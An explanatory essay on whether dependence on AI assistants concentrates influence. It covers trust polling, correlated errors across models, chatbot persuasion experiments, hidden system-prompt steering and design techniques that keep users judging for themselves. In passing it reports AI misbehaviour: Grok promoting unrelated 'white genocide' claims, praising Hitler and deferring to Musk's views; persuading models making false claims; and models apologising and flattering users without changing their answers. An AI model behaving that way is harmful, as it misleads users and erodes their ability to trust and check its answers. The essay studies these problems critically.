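The advice they receive may differ from what their pastor would say. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) describes three studies by a group of universities, which found that AI models tend to leave religion out when people ask about matters like grief, forgiveness or marriage, and that they subtly steer people considering conversion towards some faiths and away from others. A believer who also asks her priest about her marriage would probably notice that the AI's answer left out God. Someone considering conversion would be much less likely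 to notice a slight tilt towards one faith, especially if she was asking an AI because she didn't yet have a priest.

### Is there a trend?

Most of these surveys show a gap at a single point in time. The OECD has measured trust in government since 2021 but added questions about AI only in the latest wave. Barna's comparison with pastors comes from a single survey. To show trust moving from institutions to AI, researchers would have to find that trust in institutions fell and trust in AI rose, preferably among the same people.

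The Collective Intelligence Project comes closest to measuring such a shift, because it has repeatedly asked whether AI could make better decisions than government representatives. It reported that agreement rose slightly in each of three rounds in 2025. But 38% agreed across those rounds combined, and 36.6% agreed in the ninth round. With about a thousand people in a round, chance can easily move a result by three points either way, so there is no sign of a lasting rise.

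The polling company Ipsos has the longest survey series. Its 2025 survey covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries, and the *AI Index* compares the results with those from earlier years. The table shows the share of people who agreed with each statement.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI products have more benefits than drawbacks** | 52% | 54% | 55% | 59% |
| **AI products make me nervous** | 39% | 52% | 50% | 52% |
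| **I trust AI not to discriminate** | – | 56% | 54% | 55% |
| **I trust companies using AI to protect my data** | – | 50% | 47% | 48% |

People now consider AI more useful but are also more nervous about it, and most of the increase in nervousness came in the year after ChatGPT's release. Responses to the two statements about trust have hardly changed, although hundreds of millions of people started using chatbots over the same period. The list of countries changed from year to year, so small differences are hard to interpret, and the last of these surveys is from spring 2025.

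Trust in institutions was falling before people could ask chatbots for advice. UN DESA's *The Erosion of Trust* (2025), a United Nations policy brief, describes a steady decline from one generation to the next and projects that it will continue as today's teenagers grow older. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported a survey in which a quarter of Europeans said they would prefer AI to make policy decisions. Hardly any of them could have had a good experience of AI advice by then, so many were probably expressing dissatisfaction with politicians.

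People who lose trust in institutions don't necessarily trust AI instead. The Edelman Trust Institute's *2026 Edelman Trust Barometer Global Report* (2026) finds that they are retreating into smaller, familiar circles of people who share their views. The knee patient might listen to her sister and the friend who had the operation rather than the surgeon or the assistant. But an assistant that remembers her for years and usually agrees with her could become part of that circle.

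## Does reliance on a few systems concentrate influence?

An assistant that advises the knee patient also advises millions of other people, and each of them may be right to rely on it. But when everyone in a group consults the same source and one of them is wrong, the others are more likely to be wrong too.

### Why sensible choices can add up badly

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed how a group can judge better than its members. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, so one person's mistake says nothing about whether her neighbour is mistaken too. On average about 30 of them are wrong, and the majority is wrong only if at least 51 are. The probability of that is the sum, for *k* from 51 to 101, of

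C(101, *k*) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 101. It comes to about 0.0013%, or one question in 77,000.

Now suppose all 101 ask the same AI system, which is right 90% of the time, and vote as it recommends. Each is then right 90% of the time instead of 70%. But when the system is wrong, all 101 vote wrong, so the majority is wrong on one question in ten.

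The table shows what happens if only some of them follow the system and the rest keep judging for themselves.

| People following the system | Average person is right | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 70% | 0.0013% |
| **20** | 74% | 0.7% |
| **30** | 76% | 5.8% |
| **40** | 78% | 9.9% |
| **101** | 90% | 10% |

By the time 40 of the 101 people defer to the system, majority voting offers almost no protection against its errors. If the system is wrong, the majority is right only if at least 51 of the other 61 people are right, which happens only about 1% of the time. Individual accuracy keeps rising as more people defer, so nobody would see a reason to stop by looking at her own record.

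Real voters are not independent, however. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, acknowledge that political scientists have long made this objection to Condorcet, because voters follow the same news and live through the same events. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, *r*, which is 0 if two people's errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together exactly. If you average the estimates of *N* equally accurate people, they are worth about

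*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent people. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. At 0.2, 101 people are worth about five independent ones. As a rough guide, a majority of five independent people who are each right 70% of the time is right 84% of the time, which is worse than the AI's 90%.

So a group doesn't always lose by deferring to one good system. Whether it loses depends on how much independent judgement its members already had, and real crowds have far less than Condorcet's jury theorem assumes.

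Many decisions also involve no vote. Knee patients choose their treatments individually, and as in the earlier two-judge example, fewer of them choose wrongly if they follow the system. But suppose the system wrongly recommends surgery to everyone with one type of tear. When patients and surgeons disagreed, some of those patients had physiotherapy, and a researcher could notice that they recovered just as well as those who had surgery. If they all have surgery, she has nobody to compare them with.

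### How many assistants people use

ChatGPT, with 1.2 billion weekly users, is still the largest assistant, but its lead has shrunk. In January 2026 the web analytics company Similarweb estimated that ChatGPT received about 65% of visits to AI chatbot websites and Google's Gemini about 22%. A year earlier the figures were about 87% and 6%.

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each assistant's share of visits and adding the results. The sum is the probability that two randomly chosen visits go to the same assistant, and 1 divided by that sum is the number of equally popular assistants that would be just as concentrated. By this measure, the market had the equivalent of about 1.3 assistants at the start of 2025 and 2.1 a year later, so it was still very concentrated but becoming less so.

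Counts of website visits leave out the use of phone apps and the AI answers that Google puts above its search results, so they probably understate Google's share. They also combine countries where people use different assistants. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in mainland China, where people use assistants such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

### Do different assistants make the same mistakes?

A second assistant is a useful check only if it is often right when the first is wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked among the three wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually ten possible answers, they matched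 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which makes it less likely that better models will correct one another.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because people also tend to make the same mistakes, as the bat-and-ball puzzle shows, and a well-written wrong answer can tempt anyone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, often because one wrong option was attractive. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

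Other tests also suggest that large groups of models provide little independent judgement. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models make rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models. By the formula above, 30 answers from different models are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only about 1.7. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), 17 models that answer questions about images were statistically equivalent to fewer than three independent voters.

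Most of these models are not ones people consult every day, but leading models have a similar problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had leading models judge which of two answers was better. It found an average error correlation of 0.42 between models from different companies, about the same as between different versions of Gemini. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models all failed on about 3% of the questions in each of two test sets. This was much more than their average correlation would predict, even with only one model from each company included. The rate is uncertain because all the models failed on only 22 questions. But on such questions, the knee patient could ask every assistant she has heard of and get a wrong answer each time.

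*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), however, compared models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors, while several other models were correlated at about 0.9. This is weaker evidence than the larger tests because it covers so few tasks, but it suggests that the value of a second opinion depends on which two assistants you ask.

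Spiro's study comes closest to testing the kind of judgement people might hand over to AI. He asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events from Metaculus, a website where people predict events such as elections and scientific results. He calls the three models "a single oracle with noise", having found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77.

That description is too strong, because some of the correlation comes from how he measured error. If something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster will have given it too low a probability, so their errors will be correlated even if they never influenced each other. The models did share a real bias toward overestimating how often the answer would be yes, and they were much less accurate than the website's human forecasters.

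Spiro then tested whether those forecasters had moved towards the models' views after ChatGPT was released. On 179 questions that were open at the time, they had, but only by about as much as you would expect from people learning what was going to happen. The test had a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one he estimated. He also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones made after January 2023, when few people would have been using ChatGPT for forecasting. The test is therefore weak evidence about people who have used an assistant every day for years.

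### Similar answers and similar writing

Most questions about how to live don't have one right answer, so researchers also measure whether models give different people the same ideas. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models. They converted each answer into numbers representing its meaning, then used these to score how similar the answers were. A score near 1 means that two answers say almost the same thing. Average scores for answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models said that time is a river. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two models from the Chinese company Alibaba gave the same nine-word motto.

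Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this evidence is much weaker than it looks. Jiang and colleagues had compared their similarity scores with those for answers to unrelated requests, which are very low. Two answers to the same request share a subject and often a format, so they can score highly even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, a level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence.

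Some of the effect remains in their reanalysis. Pairs of the original answers scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, about 80% of the answers included a river. However, answers about time were among the least varied for the 12 subjects they tried, and changing the instructions reliably made answers more varied. Neither paper asked people the same questions, and plenty of people would also say that time is a river. But Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett that compared models with people on creative tasks and found the models' answers much more alike.

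People who write with a model can end up sounding alike. Padmakumar and He (2024) had 38 people write argumentative essays alone, with GPT-3, or with a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback. Essays written with the feedback-trained version were more alike, mainly because of the sentences the model contributed. The sentences people wrote themselves were no less varied. Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some of their roughly 300 writers story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the resulting stories as more creative, particularly those by less creative writers, but the stories resembled each other more.

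There is much less evidence about views, and the WildChat analysis described earlier measured only what people typed. Views might also move apart. In their working draft, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that people could come to frame issues in the same few ways while a personalised assistant strengthens each person's existing beliefs. For example, two voters might both learn from an assistant to think of immigration as a question of public spending, and become more certain of opposite conclusions.

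A slant shared by assistants might last longer than one in a newspaper because it is harder to notice. If a newspaper prints something false, its rivals can read it and say so. Conversations with an assistant are private, so a million people can receive the same slanted answer without any of them knowing that the others did.

### How far a conversation moves opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on political persuasion. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults each spent about nine minutes discussing one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. On average across the conditions tested, they ended up 9.4 points closer to that position on a 100-point scale than people who hadn't had such a conversation. When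 the researchers recontacted participants from one experiment a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

Giving the model information about the person added less than half a point on average. The best simple instruction, to use facts and evidence, produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for just telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

When told to use information, one version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because when the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that packs 25 claims into a short conversation may get more of them wrong, and few people can check that many while chatting.

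A company that knows how to train for persuasion has an advantage. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points in persuasiveness because of how OpenAI had trained them, a larger difference than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. But the researchers also made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as GPT-4o, by training a second model to pick its most convincing replies. Many people could do that, so persuasive ability alone won't give a few companies control over opinion, though having a billion users might.

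For their main experiment, published in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. According to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), the Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Opposition voters moved by about ten points in similar experiments in Canada and Poland. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that about a third of the effect remained after a month and that political advertising usually shifts votes by less than one percentage point.

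That comparison slightly overstates the chatbots' effect, because rating a candidate more warmly isn't the same as voting for them. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared the two more directly. Talking to a chatbot raised support by 20 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay lower, in-state college fees, while watching a campaign video raised it by 13.5. But the video lasted at most a minute and the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words, so people spent much longer with the chatbot's arguments.

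Conversations with AI models can also change what people do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), people who talked to a persuasive model were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. The model mostly got people who already agreed with the petition to sign it. Versions of the model that changed more minds didn't produce more signatures.

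### When the assistant helps you write

The model openly argued for something in all these trials, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that the Americans in Lin's experiment knew in advance that it would. Someone who asks an assistant for help with a letter doesn't expect it to argue for anything.

Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. Others had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. They weren't told that its suggestions favoured one side. People with the slanted assistant were more likely to argue for its side, and they leaned further that way when the researchers later asked for their own opinion. Many hadn't noticed that the suggestions were slanted.

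A follow-up by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with more than 2,500 participants, found similar shifts on several political and social issues. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shifts.

People may have been persuading themselves. If you accept a suggested sentence saying that social media brings families together, you have made that argument in your own name, and it is awkward to disagree with it a minute later. The shift might therefore fade, and neither experiment shows that it lasts for months. But this kind of influence is closer to final authority than a debate with a chatbot, because the writer doesn't realise there is anything to check.

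### Paid experiments and ordinary life

Sceptics think these experiments exaggerate AI's effect on public opinion, because participants are paid to pay attention and most people don't want to spend nine minutes discussing politics with a chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that persuading one voter with a chatbot would cost a campaign $48 to $74, including the cost of getting voters into the conversation, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The paper still concludes that chatbots probably don't yet pose a substantial threat, because campaigns can't easily get enough people to talk to them.

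*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) supports part of this argument. It found that AI was more persuasive than elite debaters, including four world champions. But how many people hear a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. Felix Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, thinks elected leaders who ignore the law are a much greater danger.

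The sceptics are right about campaigns, because a party that builds a chatbot has to find people willing to use it, and voters also hear from the other party. But the company behind a popular assistant already has users who come to it with questions. Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote* includes an expert's point that exposure in ordinary life is continuous and adds up, so short experiments might understate the effect.

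Nobody has measured how much an ordinary answer shifts opinion, but the effect is probably much smaller than nine points, because an ordinary answer isn't written to persuade. The most important question these trials leave open is whether the effect of a small slant builds up over hundreds of conversations or wears off between them.

### Who can steer the answers

A company can change its assistant's answers for everyone at once, sometimes by editing a few lines of text. Most assistants receive a system prompt, standing instructions that users don't normally see. Several incidents in 2025 involving Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network X, show how easily these changes happen.

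In February, users discovered that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, and said it would publish Grok's prompts and review changes more carefully.

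In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic comments. xAI said that an update, live for 16 hours, had made Grok imitate the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. Grok's instructions had also told it not to worry about offending people who were politically correct. That month, users noticed that the newly released Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on subjects like Israel and the Palestinians. xAI said that nobody had told Grok to do this, and that because it had no opinion of its own, it looked for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could match the company's views.

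People caught all of these quickly because the results were so crude. If an employee had instead made Grok slightly more favourable to one side of a dispute over taxes, users would have had little reason to look for the change. The writing experiments suggest that many wouldn't have noticed it.

Governments can influence AI systems' answers through the companies that build them. In the United States, a July 2025 executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" told agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order doesn't regulate what companies offer the public, but a company that wants federal contracts might find it easier to adjust one model for everybody than to maintain two. The order also gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma that models should avoid, and many Americans wouldn't consider that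 choice neutral.

China directly regulates the AI assistants that the public uses. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to people in mainland China have had to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that could incite people to overthrow the state. Under a technical standard issued in 2024, they are supposed to keep at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse to answer and make sure it refuses at least 95% of them. These rules can also affect people abroad, because Chinese companies publish many of their models for anyone to download. Other developers can partly undo these effects by retraining the models. In 2025, the American company Perplexity released a version of a DeepSeek model retrained to answer questions the original avoided.

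Companies can also influence governments. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that a government buying an AI system also takes on the values its developer trained into it, and that officials may then apply rules no legislature chose.

Some slants are unintended. In Lin's experiments, chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although the chatbots were all instructed to stick to the facts. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini overestimated how often events would happen, though nobody had asked them to. Such tendencies come from training data and from the ratings used in training, and the developer may not know about them.

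It can be hard to tell these sources of influence apart. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite research by Buyl and colleagues showing that models reflect the ideology of their creators. A company may have wanted this, a government may have required it, or the engineers may have read the same books and newspapers as the people who rated the answers. The cause affects whether a user can escape the influence. She can avoid one company's slant by switching to a rival, and a government's by using a foreign model if she is allowed to. If models from every company share a tendency, switching won't help, and journalists will have no one's motives to expose.

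### How to tell whether concentration is rising

A better measure of concentrated influence than market share alone would be the probability that, if an assistant gives one person a wrong answer, a second person who asks the same question gets the same wrong answer. Two assistants that make the same errors are little better than one, even if they split the market evenly.

Suppose people who use the same assistant always get the same answer, and that when one assistant is wrong, any other gives the same wrong answer 40% of the time. At January 2026 market shares, two people have about a 47% chance of using the same assistant. If the first person gets a wrong answer, the second gets the same one about 68% of the time (0.47 + 0.53 × 0.4). With ten equally popular assistants, the figure would be 46% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4). With a thousand, it would still be just above 40%, unless the assistants became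 less alike.

Researchers could estimate this every few months by putting the same new questions to the most popular assistants. The questions would need to cover health, money and politics, since existing tests consist largely of exam questions. If the figure rose while ChatGPT's market share fell, people would be getting the same wrong answers more often even as the market became more competitive.

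That would only measure what assistants tell people. Researchers could use model updates to find out whether people believe it. When an update changes what one assistant says about a topic such as rent control, researchers could survey its users and its rivals' users before and after the update. If its users moved towards the new answer and the others didn't, the assistant probably changed its users' minds. Companies could test this more cleanly by giving the update to a random half of users first. Influence would be growing more concentrated if these shifts became larger from year to year, lasted longer and reached more people.

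Some of those shifts would be improvements. If an assistant stops repeating a myth about vaccines and its users stop believing it, the users have come to agree because they are better informed. Researchers would therefore have to separately track questions where the new answer is wrong and questions where reasonable people disagree. They should also ask whether people had checked the answer elsewhere.

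## Can assistants be designed to remain advisers?

A good doctor can say exactly what she would do about a torn cartilage and still leave the decision to her patient. She explains how sure she is and what would change her mind, and suggests a second opinion if the choice is close. Optimists think developers can build AI assistants that do the same.

When millions of people rely on the same assistant, one mistake can spread to all of them, but a good habit could spread the same way because developers can change the assistant's answers for everyone at once. People's own habits also seem open to change. In the puzzle experiments described earlier, people rejected wrong advice twice as often when they received pay and feedback. An assistant might produce some of the same improvement by prompting people to stop and think at the right moment.

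### What developers have promised

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train Claude, contains the most detailed commitments. Anthropic wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives, to be wary of promoting its own views and to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. Because Claude talks with so many people, Anthropic reasons, nudging them towards its opinions could affect society far more than one person doing the same. On political subjects, Claude should by default give balanced information in neutral terms and not volunteer opinions.

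Anthropic accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection," such as asking for code without wanting to learn to write it. It also thinks people can reasonably depend on AI as they do on a good doctor or an encyclopedia, even when they can't check the answers, provided their trust responds to how reliable the source is. It also wants Claude to avoid giving vague answers just to escape controversy, so an assistant that met all these standards would still give many verdicts.

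OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the equivalent document for ChatGPT, starts from a different idea of autonomy. OpenAI calls the assistant a tool and aims to maximise users' freedom to use and customise it. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* adds that models should help people make their own best decisions without steering them. *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains why models should follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users in a set order. If OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality on a very broad scale. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August 2026 revision of the Spec clarified the guidance on false premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits."

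The two approaches differ most for a user who wants a bare verdict on everything. On OpenAI's account, she exercises her autonomy by asking for one. Anthropic also wants Claude to consider whether she would approve of the habit if she thought about it. This protects her more, but it requires Claude to guess what she would think.

Even-handedness is only a default at both Anthropic and OpenAI. A business that builds an app on Claude can turn off balanced perspectives, for instance to let people practise debating. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentator's list of the February 2025 rules, puts objectivity among the defaults that users can change.

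Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind have proposed three tests for a trustworthy assistant, though their paper is a research proposal and does not commit Google to anything. The first test, competence, would require developers to show that a system meets an agreed standard in each subject before releasing it widely. This includes showing that it can tell established facts from inference, opinion and speculation. The second, falsifiability, would require the system to present claims so that other people can prove them wrong. It would list its evidence, show how it weighed conflicting findings and state when its conclusion would no longer hold. The third, epistemic virtue, includes being truthful, admitting the limits of one's knowledge and revising conclusions when the evidence changes.

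Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning a model displays can be a plausible story produced after the fact, and the knee patient cannot check whether it reflects how the model weighed the evidence. Falsifiability would probably help her most. If the advice states that it would change if her knee locks, she can check for locking herself, however the model arrived at the advice.

It is hard to tell how well models meet these commitments. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4o complied with the Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The tests cover the whole Spec, including tone and personality, so a model could score well overall and still do little to support users' independent thinking.

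### One question, two answers

Suppose the knee patient tells an assistant that she is 52 and has a torn cartilage, and asks whether she should have the operation.

It might reply: "You don't need surgery. Physiotherapy works just as well for this kind of tear and avoids the risks of an operation. Would you like a six-week exercise plan?"

Or it might reply: "I'd try physiotherapy first. In trials of age-related tears, people who did exercises were in about as much pain a year or two later as people who had surgery, and I've linked to two of the trials. I'm less sure about your knee, because I haven't examined it and don't know what your work involves. If it locks and you can't straighten it, my advice would change, and I'd see a surgeon soon. The best argument for surgery is that some people try physiotherapy and end up having the operation anyway. Which way were you leaning?"

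Both replies openly recommend the same treatment. But the second gives her a reason to mention that she lays tiles for a living, and a way to find out that the advice is wrong for her. It also takes several times as long to read.

### How the techniques work

The second reply ends with its question, but an assistant could ask for the user's own answer before giving advice. Once people have seen an answer, they find it hard to know what they would have thought without it. In the earlier two-judge example, seven of the AI's ten mistakes were among the 34 questions on which the person disagreed with it. She can identify those 34 only if she has already formed her own view. But people who commit to an answer may defend it against better advice.

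An assistant can ask questions instead of giving a verdict. This works when the user already has the information that matters, such as whether she can afford a month off work after surgery. It doesn't help if she needs to know how often the surgery fails, because she can't learn that by reflecting.

An AI that states its uncertainty can show people which answers to check. The AI in the earlier example makes ten mistakes in 100 questions, and four of them are in the ten questions on which it is much less reliable. If it warned the user about exactly those ten, and she took them to a specialist who was always right, she would catch all four mistakes. If she took ten questions chosen at random, she would catch one on average.

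Citing sources also saves users effort, because checking one claim against a linked trial is quicker than researching the whole subject. But a link helps only if someone opens it and the page supports the claim. Marchal and colleagues suggest visual markers that show at a glance whether a claim rests on a scientific consensus or a handful of blogs.

*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes making opposing arguments central to the design. Several AI systems would work on a question, with at least one acting as devil's advocate, and the user would have to settle their disagreement. The paper calls this "scaffolded cognitive friction." The experiment by Palod and colleagues gives the idea some support, since people who saw arguments on both sides accepted fewer wrong answers. However, if an assistant is right 99 times in 100, its devil's advocate will nearly always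 be arguing for a wrong answer, and may do so persuasively. Systems built on similar models may also agree on the same mistake.

Finally, an assistant can send people to a human adviser. A surgeon, for example, can examine a patient's knee and has to answer for her advice. But if every answer ends with a referral, people soon start to skip it.

### What happened when researchers tried them

Research on these techniques began before ChatGPT. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to choose first, wait for the advice or click to see it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the AI's recommendation and explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the benefits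 went mainly to people who enjoy thinking hard.

Later experiments tested gentler methods. Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2023) found that people were better at spotting flawed arguments when an AI phrased its explanation as a question than when it told them what was wrong. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with an AI search engine. When the AI's answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Less personal phrases, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

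A larger trial compared questions with direct advice. The Behavioural Insights Team, or BIT, is a research company that started as a unit of the British government. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes how 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States responded to scenarios that tend to produce predictable mistakes:

- **Sunk cost:** A club has booked a hotel room for a meeting, and then a library offers a better room for free. The club can't get its money back, so it shouldn't matter whether it has already paid $300 or only $30.
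- **Outcome bias:** A taxi driver takes the route that is less often late, gets stuck behind a truck and has to choose a route for the next trip. One bad journey is a poor reason to switch.
- **Decoy:** A magazine sells a cheap online subscription and an expensive one that includes print. Some people also see a print-only subscription at the higher price, which makes the expensive package look like a bargain.

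One group had no AI. A second could choose to chat with an assistant that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a third had to send it at least one message before answering. The fourth also had to send a message, but BIT had told that group's assistant to ask questions and not give answers. The first three rows of the table show how many percentage points the irrelevant detail shifted people's choices, so smaller numbers are better.

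| | No AI | Optional AI | Required AI, gives answers | Required AI, asks questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sunk cost** | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| **Outcome bias** | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| **Decoy** | 10 | 18 | 30 | 17 |
| **Finished the study** | 94% | 83% | 70% | 65% |

Direct answers greatly reduced the first two biases but tripled the effect of the decoy. The assistant that gave them often recognised the decoy and warned that it was pushing people towards the expensive package, but still recommended that package because it was obviously better than the decoy. The assistant that asked questions had no clear effect on any of the three biases. People seem to have followed the judgement of the assistant that gave answers, whether good or bad, more than that of the one that asked questions. Which design is better therefore depends on how often the assistant is right.

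BIT also asked people to guess how many babies are born in the United States each day, after showing them a random number. The typical guess was about 24,000 higher among people who saw 50,000 than among those who saw 100. Direct answers cut that difference to about 2,000. Questions didn't reliably reduce it, which isn't surprising, because few people know the figure (about 9,900).

The questioning assistant did change how people judged a moral dilemma. Most people approve of switching a runaway train onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five, but not of pushing a man in front of it to save five. The gap in approval between the two cases was about 14 points smaller among people who had used the questioning assistant, perhaps because it made them notice how similar the cases are. It is debatable whether that is an improvement. Many philosophers would treat the cases differently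 because pushing the man uses him as a means to save the others.

None of these benefits seemed to last. When BIT took the AI away and gave people new scenarios involving decoys and sunk costs, it found no significant differences between the groups. Many people also dropped out of the study, and if they would have answered very differently from those who stayed, several of the effects could shrink or even reverse.

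A longer programme of questioning may do more. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (Gousopoulos, 2026) studied 270 secondary-school students working out how a community should respond to climate change. One group used an AI that asked for evidence and raised counter-arguments but refused to make the decision. Another did the same project with printed questions and a teacher's help, and a third had ordinary lessons. On a 7-to-28 scale of reasoning quality, the AI group gained 5.99 points, the printed-questions group 4.63 and the ordinary-lessons group 2.59. The project without AI therefore accounted for about 60% of the AI group's lead over ordinary lessons. The AI helped most with planning how to carry out a decision and how to tell whether it was working.

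Students who more often checked the AI's claims against their sources improved more (a correlation of 0.52). But the number of messages they sent predicted improvement almost as well, so keen students may simply have done more of everything. Gousopoulos assigned whole classes to each method, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the AI from that of the class. None of the 1,890 ratings went down from the first test to the second, which is odd for a four-level scale and may mean the markers knew which worksheets came first. No group used an AI that gave answers, so the study can't show that an AI that asks questions works better.

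### What models do when users disagree

An adviser should change its mind when someone gives it a good reason, but not merely because someone objects. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by sending scripted objections to their answers, such as "That's completely false" or "You're not qualified to advise on this." Another model classified the 32,340 replies.

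The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with a different one in 1.5%. Keeping it was usually right on factual questions, because about 96% of the original answers were correct and the objections contained no evidence. These results look better than those of an earlier test by Laban and colleagues, in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time after being asked "are you sure?", but the two tests used different questions and models.

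Less helpfully, the models apologised, praised the user or otherwise sided with her in 85% of replies. A third of all replies contained an explicit apology, and in 59% of those the model kept its original claim. A user who reads "You're right, I apologise" may believe the assistant has reconsidered, and then trust an answer that hasn't changed.

Only 12% of replies named a source, such as a health agency, that she could look up. The models couldn't search the web in this test, so assistants with search may do better.

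Models referred users to outside experts or sources in 57% of replies about health advice and 49% about legal advice, but only about 15% about religious advice and 14% about political advice. Alnasser and colleagues suggest that the difference depends partly on whether there is an obvious professional to recommend. A person struggling with her faith could talk to a priest or an old friend, but an assistant seems less likely to suggest it. The researchers counted only replies to objections, so someone who never objects might see fewer referrals.

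The models also varied widely, with GPT-5.2 dropping its claim in 0.8% of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40%. More capable models didn't consistently behave alike, which suggests that much depends on how each company trains its models. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to change the behaviour through design, though the models tested are now at least several months old.

### Friction has to survive the market

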